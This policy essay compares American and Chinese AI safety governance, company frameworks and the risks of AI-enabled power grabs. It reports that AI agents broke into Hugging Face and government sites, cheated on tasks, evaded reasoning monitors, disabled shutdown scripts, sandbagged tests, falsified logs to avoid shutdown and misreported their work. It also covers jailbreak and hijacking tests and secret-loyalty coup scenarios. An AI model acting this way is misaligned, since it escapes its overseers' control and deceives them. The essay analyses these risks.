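The September agreement is the most solid because both governments announced it. The White House says they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American and Chinese governments' versions side by side, and the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

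It isn't clear that the channel would carry the warnings that matter most. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. The attack on Hugging Face, a private company, might not have qualified. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

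Bessent's account is the main source for the Shenzhen understanding. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. If both countries kept to it, a malfunctioning system would be less likely to start a war. The understanding would do almost nothing to prevent abuse of power, because a human can still order an unjust attack.

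Biden's officials held one formal meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's understanding with Beijing covers more kinds of military action but is vaguer, and the incident channel is new. Trump, who talks about dominance, has therefore got at least as much from Beijing on AI as Biden did when he talked about safety. Brundage and Werner had suggested this might happen, because Trump likes deals and cares less than Biden did about defending a liberal international order.

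Few people involved expect much from the US-China AI talks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former US officials saying that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Even a firm believer in dominance could value that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

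### Agreements with everyone else

The administration is much less willing to join wider agreements. After Vance's speech in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States did not sign, even though the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, so dominance language can't be the whole explanation.

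Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The administration had already rejected that kind of proposal. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

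A bilateral deal is a reasonable preference, since the United States and China build nearly all the most capable models and a treaty among 190 governments would take years. But Washington is declining to join multilateral efforts, and Abiri writes that it has also pressed its allies to deregulate. If the leading country shapes the rules elsewhere, as Anthropic argues, that pressure could raise accident risk well beyond American borders.

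### Are words good evidence?

Officials may mean it when they say the aim is dominance. They have used similar language for almost two years, in Washington, Paris and Shenzhen, and Executive Order 14179 gave the word "dominance" legal consequences for federal agencies' earlier work on AI.

The other reading is that talk of dominance is a way to sell AI policy to Americans. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. The administration says it must dominate China, but it has sold China advanced chips, then restricted them, and negotiated with it throughout. In a single interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

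The more differently a cautious and an incautious government would behave, the more each kind of evidence should count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with a 50% estimate that an administration would use part of a long lead for safety.

| What the administration does | How likely if it would use the lead for safety | How likely if it wouldn't | Chance that it would, after this evidence |
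|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about dominance | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Refuses to make testing mandatory | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Negotiates with Beijing about AI risks | 80% | 50% | 29% |

The talk counts for less than the refusal because it is easy and popular, so even a cautious president might indulge in it. The negotiations only partly offset the other two, since a president who never meant to slow down would also want warning of a Chinese accident. The calculation treats the three as independent, but they aren't quite, because the belief that rules make the country lose its lead could produce both the talk and the refusal.

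Dominance language has been a good guide to Trump's resistance to binding limits on American developers, but a poor guide to chip policy and to whether he would hold talks with Xi. Using a lead for safety would probably require some binding limits. He could change his mind about them after a bad enough accident, as he partly did on testing after the hacking scares of 2026. The September and November agreements with China would then help a little, because the two governments could build on them.

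## Does safety work inside American companies make up for missing law?

No American law lets officials hold back a frontier model, so the company that built it decides whether it is safe to release. The leading companies have developed voluntary practices to help them decide. They write safety frameworks and publish system cards with most major releases, reporting how the model did in their tests. They let outsiders such as CAISI and METR test some models or investigate accidents. They also employ researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

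Companies can be frank in these reports. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its new models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. But companies also have some choice over which models get a report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that OpenAI released that model without a system card because, a spokesperson said, it was "not a frontier model". SB 53 has since removed some of that choice, though only for models above its computing threshold.

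### Promises with conditions attached

In February 2025, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it remained committed to the promises it had made at AI summits in Britain and South Korea. Two months later it revised its main safety document.

Under OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

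The revision made some promises stricter. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would write separate reports on whether its safeguards worked and keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models that a company uses internally. But it objected that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

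Other promises became looser. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported. This was one of the few parts of the framework with much bearing on abuse of power. The subject has since come back because of the law. OpenAI now publishes a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and that one does cover harmful manipulation. (European rules are the likelier reason, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has little room for it.)

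OpenAI's use of two documents may also limit what California can enforce. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, while the legal document applies only the relevant parts. If SB 53 allows fines only for violating the legal document, OpenAI's most ambitious promises may still be voluntary.

In the most important change, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. That may well be true, but it means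 these two companies' caution depends partly on how careful their competitors are.

### The framework slows a model down

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test on August 7, 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest run until August 28.

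OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new system checks everything a model writes during training and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It increases the computing power needed for a training run by roughly 20%. OpenAI requires it for all its most capable models during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company had underestimated what the model that attacked Hugging Face could do, so it had not monitored that model in this way.

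Scott Alexander estimated that safety laws would add about 2% to the cost of training. OpenAI voluntarily accepted a burden about ten times as large on part of its work. Even if the 20% applied to all the computing American companies do, the earlier arithmetic implies that they would lose only ten to 19 days from a lead of four to eight months. OpenAI evidently thought the burden was worthwhile, which weakens the claim that much lighter rules would lose the race.

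On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. During tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the July incident to see whether a model facing a very hard hacking task would attack the systems around it instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough and began releasing Astra two days later, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted to a few testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

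The framework restrained OpenAI. The company slowed a valuable product, and 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. But OpenAI had written the rule, run the tests and judged the results, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. Outsiders had two days to dispute its reasoning before the first customers got the model.

### The model OpenAI shelved

The best evidence that voluntary work can stop a release came on September 28, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.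 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

These are failures of alignment, and neither the June order on testing nor the state laws would have barred a company from releasing the model because of them.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month, though. It had just disclosed that some of its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and the White House was about to host AI executives to sign the safety accord. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so a pause in training may have set it back less than usual. These circumstances don't make the decision insincere,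 but they made it easier than in most months to hold back a model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier model delayed it by weeks rather than years. That is roughly the delay a country only a few months ahead can absorb. Zeff calls the shelving a rare case among major developers, so it is better evidence of what a company can do under pressure than of what companies usually do.

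### Who checks the company?

Outside evaluation works only if employees can talk to the evaluators. On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also gives the researchers' side. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes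 OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Without the messages, nobody outside the company can tell who is right. A company has secrets to protect, and a researcher who is sincere about safety can still share too much. Either way, anyone at OpenAI who deals with an outside evaluator now has a reason to say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's statements had already discouraged open disagreement.

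State law probably doesn't fill this gap, because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Legislators could easily extend them to reports to approved evaluators.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In response, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

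The companies hadn't released these models, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the July attack began in an internal test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a week before the Axios report, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. That improves on a framework concerned mainly with release, but the public still has to rely on leaks to learn that the people closest to the strongest models are uneasy about them.

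### A wide gap between companies

OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence of how its competitors behave. In early December, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. Rates for American models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
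| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after shelving GPT-6.1, so the extra work may have helped. The score may make the model look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. The two Google models' scores differ by a factor of nearly eight, which suggests that a company's safety research doesn't automatically reach all its products. Cheating on a task is far less serious than a catastrophe, but an agent that cheats when a task gets hard has something in common with the agents that attacked Hugging Face to look for test answers.

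Broader assessments also find large differences between companies. For its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it campaigns against racing to build such systems. The grades were also given before SB 53 took effect and before the accidents of 2026. They still suggest that even the best companies were doing only moderately well.

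### The best company, the average or the worst?

Which company matters most depends on the danger. For ordinary failures, such as an office agent faking its results, the best measure is an average weighted by each model's usage. The unweighted average of Gray Swan's five figures is about 25%, which is not close to any of them.

For a disaster that any developer could cause, the least careful company matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a careless one has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 12.7%. Halving the risk at all three careful companies lowers that only to 11.3%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 7.8%. Misuse is similar, since a criminal can pick whichever capable model refuses least.

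The leading company matters most for dangers that only the most advanced systems pose, because it meets them first. The three models that cheated least are also among the most capable on sale, so the leaders appear to be more careful than the companies behind them, which is some comfort to supporters of an American lead. But the others soon catch up in capability, and a careless company may then release a model about as powerful as one that a careful company hesitated to release a few months earlier.

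Voluntary safety work falls furthest short of law when a competitor doesn't want to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise the standard among leading companies, and have probably gone further than Congress would have required, but they can do little about that competitor. A binding minimum would mainly change the worst companies, which create most of the risk in the example.

### What keeps companies careful

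Staff have probably been the strongest restraint on American AI companies. The concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's own researchers, and resignations and public warnings preceded Altman's suggestion that month of a voluntary pause. Staff have this influence because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that loses them falls behind. But staff pressure is weakest at companies that don't hire people who worry about safety, which are the companies that most need restraint. It could also fade at OpenAI if the October dismissals discourage employees from speaking up.

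Liability gives every company a reason to take care, including those whose staff don't object. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack will test how strong that reason is, though a court may take years to decide it. Like SB 53's fines, the suit could also lead companies to promise less.

Concern for reputation encourages companies to work on safety while customers and officials are paying attention. They were in the summer and autumn of 2026, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety after its model escaped. In April 2025, with no comparable scandal in the news, OpenAI loosened its safety framework and released a model without a system card. Investors could push for more or less caution, since they would lose a good deal of money if the company caused a disaster or fell behind.

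The companies have been most careful just after something went wrong. Competitive pressure doesn't fade as that caution can, so a long quiet period would test their restraint more than the past six months have.

### Limits for everyone

OpenAI no longer argues that each company can be left to restrain itself. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise them as safety improves. At each threshold, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Monitoring across companies was Balesni's subject, and OpenAI had announced his dismissal less than two months earlier. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back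 alone loses ground, and describes its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage.

Developers need a common measure of capability for the limits to work. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and companies can compare it over time.

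Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI had to pause this kind of training in August. Kaplan objects to the measure, but the two companies seem fairly close on the principle. Neither the threshold nor the way to pass the first check is settled, and an agreement between the two most careful companies would leave out the ones with the worst results.

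OpenAI has also asked for legal requirements. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, said that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to "enact safety and security requirements" for developers and for the companies that run their models. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, but it could not make Google or xAI do the same.

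## How do Chinese safety rules and company practice compare?

The Chinese government could almost certainly make a company hold back a dangerous model, which no American official has the legal power to do. So far, Beijing has used its authority over AI mainly to control what chatbots say about politics and, more recently, to protect children and consumers. Its binding rules barely address severe accidents. Lax American policy does less damage to the case for an American lead if Chinese developers are even less careful.

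### What the binding rules are for

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations since 2021. Sheehan considers the 2023 regulation on generative AI by far the most important. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer must register it and ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and the developer must similarly screen the training data.

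Some of these questions protect ordinary users, but the main goal was to keep models from breaking China's censorship rules. A July 2026 report cited by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that China's technical standards for AI also increasingly include political requirements. The US agency NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, as one would expect if the rules exist to control information within China.

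Later rules focus more on consumers. Companies must label AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified this year. Labels help people recognize fake videos, but they also help the government track where content comes from.

China's regulation on AI companions took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it covers services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". Companies may not provide minors with virtual partners or family members, and they need parental consent for users under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft also required a human to take over the conversation, but the government dropped that requirement, which companies would have struggled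 to meet at scale.

### What China has added on severe risks

Chinese officials now talk openly about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China should improve its measures against this danger. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says this was his first known mention of it in connection with AI specifically, but that he may not have meant misalignment. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September for China to swiftly establish a comprehensive system to control AI risks, which suggests that it didn't yet have one.

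TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the most detailed official text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the guidance of the main internet regulator. The framework warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face.

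The previous version of the framework had already warned about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But these frameworks are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without rushing to issue more binding rules.

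China's closest thing to a binding rule on severe risks is a set of ethics review measures from April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. In principle, the measures cover research inside a company, which is largely outside the scope of the 2023 regulation on models the public uses. However, Concordia AI expects their effect to depend on details that standards bodies have yet to write, such as how to assess a risk and who is qualified to do it.

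| Measure | Main purpose | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI regulation (2023) | Political control, with some consumer protection | Yes |
| Labelling rules | Consumer protection and control of information | Yes |
| AI companion regulation (July 2026) | Consumer protection, especially for children | Yes |
| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Research ethics, possibly including severe accidents | Yes, but much of the detail is missing |
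| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | A general statement of policy | It adds no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Everything from bias to loss of control | No |
| Standards for AI agents | Mostly data leaks, misuse of tools and cascading failures | Still being written |

China may add more safety rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes planned standards that respond partly to the possibility of AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, as saying that regulation of frontier models doesn't currently require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics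 and prompt reports to the government. That isn't far from the American federal approach, and on paper it is weaker than California's SB 53.

### What a strict censor can contribute

A model trained to avoid forbidden political topics can still help someone hack into computers. Z.ai and Moonshot must follow China's content rules, but government testers found that each company's model would help develop working exploits.

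The 90% pass mark also makes a test designed for censorship poorly suited to catastrophic risks. Officials can probably tolerate one politically awkward answer in ten. But if a model refuses 90% of requests for help with a pathogen, and each rewording of a request is an independent attempt, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer.

China's regulatory experience could still be useful. Its officials have spent years writing test procedures and reviewing results, and they could add questions about pathogens or hacking to the existing approval process. They can also move quickly. The companion regulation went from draft to enforcement in about seven months.

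Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can certainly stop companies from publishing models, by legal or other means. He infers that officials didn't consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, since they allowed all three releases. But officials can only act on dangers they notice. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, but companies take part voluntarily. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that another state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

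### Chinese companies publish less

Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies published any safety evaluation results, and that none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the figures to argue for tighter chip controls. The figures also measure only disclosure. A company may test a model without publishing the results, though outsiders then have no reason to trust those results.

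Five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) connects this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Part of the American advantage in disclosure therefore comes from laws like SB 53, which the federal government has been trying to override.

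Chinese researchers study misalignment. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, has collected more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025. In one recent study, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave AI agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents falsified logs when it appeared they might be shut down. Anthropic accepts that concern is growing among Chinese researchers but says that company practice hasn't caught up. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) likewise found that the companies tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance. Because the regulator is concerned mostly with content, compliance mostly involves following content rules.

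### What the tests found

The most quoted comparison is still CAISI's September 2025 jailbreak test, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests and American models complied with 8%. The evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

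CAISI is not neutral. The president's action plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But the gap is too large to be explained by a slightly unfair choice of questions. R1-0528 is now an old model, which is a better reason for caution.

Anthropic cites an independent assessment, published in April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic gives no percentages in its summary, and it chose which study to cite.

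By July the results were less one-sided. GLM-5.2 resisted malicious cyber requests well even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although American closed models resisted longer when CAISI's automated system kept improving the attacks. GLM-5.2 did worse than American models on sensitive biology questions but was more cautious than other Chinese models.

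CAISI tested the American models with the filters their public versions use, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai's service might have done better. The test is a fair measure of what a criminal with a copy of the model could do, but not of how carefully Z.ai runs its service.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Britain's involvement makes this finding harder to dismiss as American promotion. But UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do, so the assessment doesn't show how much more readily Kimi K3 attempts attacks than the American versions on sale.

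Concordia AI has less reason to flatter American companies, though it belongs to the working group that writes Chinese AI safety standards. Its monitoring platform follows 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's results for early 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In October the newsletter reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Chinese practice seems to be improving, mostly on the problems that testers already measure.

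### The difference that open weights make

Refusals matter much less once a company publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can neither recall the model nor fix every copy. TC260, which advises the Chinese government, lists both problems in its framework, although it also complains that outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards of closed models.

American companies also publish open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI included in its DeepSeek evaluation. But several Chinese companies publish models close to their best, while the leading American companies keep their best ones closed. Anthropic gave defenders time to fix their software by restricting Mythos to trusted partners, but that time is short if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

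Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain why Beijing accepts the risk of open release. Developers around the world can improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for a shortage of computing power. Open release also helps domestic chipmakers design for those models and lets the army and banks run them offline. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to use them dangerously and the United States already has stronger models.

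The engineer's argument is only partly right. Running a top model at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, but users don't need to own any because cloud companies host these models. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. In a separate test of 41 browser-engine flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. So the added danger was probably still limited in July, but it will grow as open models improve.

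The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also say openness helps defenders, who can inspect and adapt a model. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) pairs this claim with a finding that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Defenders gain most when they get a model before attackers do, but publishing the weights gives it to everyone at once.

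Chinese companies differ in how openly they release their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its strongest models. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Supporters of an American lead say only American companies take this sort of precaution.

The government may eventually require such delays. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed in May that ordinary open models should only need registration, frontier models should pass a security assessment, and the most sensitive models should generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of weights that could help make biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal is law, but the Commerce Ministry has discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on the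 most advanced models.

### Who is more careful about accidents?

On misuse, the evidence supports the premise that American developers are more careful. The best American companies publish more about their testing and seldom give away their strongest systems, and their models refuse more dangerous requests. The gap has narrowed since 2025, and it depends on which companies one compares. The forum post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* offers the opinion that every frontier company in China has worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, but most of these companies, which number about 13, publish very little.

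There is much less evidence on misalignment. Refusal tests don't measure whether a system will deceive its developer or escape from a test. The worst known incidents happened at American companies, which have the most capable systems and disclose more about what goes wrong. A Chinese company could have had a similar accident without anyone outside China knowing.

The Chinese government has a working approval process and could stop a release, while the US government has better testers for severe risks but can't act on a bad result. Neither requires a frontier model to pass a test for catastrophic risks before release. The American advantage in preventing accidents therefore comes from companies, with help from a few US states, and federal policy adds little beyond CAISI's testing.

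### Would China be more careful if it were ahead?

All this evidence is about a country that is behind in AI. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces extraordinary dangers, the Americans will probably meet them first. Chinese officials can therefore watch what happens, block a release if necessary, and copy whatever precautions work. Waiting before writing strict rules is fairly sensible for a follower, but a leader that waits has nobody to learn from.

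A lead would also give Chinese companies fewer reasons to take risks. With enough chips, they would need outside developers less to improve their models and could spend more on testing. In a simplified race experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, so some of China's apparent carelessness may come from being behind. The United States could also become less careful if it fell behind.

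If this explanation is right, Chinese companies should take more precautions as their models become more dangerous. Z.ai's delay and GLM-5.2's better refusals fit that prediction. But if China took the lead, it would face the hardest problems immediately. Its companies would have little practice publishing safety evaluations, and its officials would have spent most of their time testing for political content.

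China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). That doesn't settle whether the government is careless about AI safety, because China had reason to distrust a plan from the head of a company that lobbies to deny it chips.

Binding rules on severe risks would be better evidence, especially if China adopted them while it was still behind, when delay would hurt it most. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* suggests a law at least as strong as SB 53, which would make Beijing's calls for cooperation more credible in Washington. China already has the regulators to enforce such a law.

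## Do American institutions still limit the abuse of AI by those in power?

People who fear a Chinese lead mostly fear what the Communist Party would do with AI that works as intended. They trust the United States more because courts, Congress, the states, rival companies, the press and voters share power there. An official who wanted to use AI against the public would have to win over or defeat several of them at once. This pluralism argument requires only that others can stop American officials, even if those officials are no better as people than Chinese ones.

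### Checks that depend on people

A court order to end an illegal surveillance programme works because the programme's managers and technicians obey the judge, or at least fear what will happen if they don't. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make such people unnecessary. They describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy:

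- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them, so nobody is left to refuse an order.
- The people who build an AI system give it a secret loyalty, which passes security tests and shows itself only after the military has deployed the system.
- A few insiders get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

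Aschenbrenner made a similar point about dictatorships, but the mechanism would work just as well in Washington. It also complicates the case for a long lead, because a company or agency far ahead of everyone, including other Americans, has the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Having several American companies at about the same level is safer in this respect, although their rivalry makes accidents more likely.

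This is a forecast, and the full version requires AI that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do. But the checks could weaken much sooner. If AI let an agency sift through phone records with 20 analysts instead of 500, it would have 480 fewer people who might object, resign or call a journalist.

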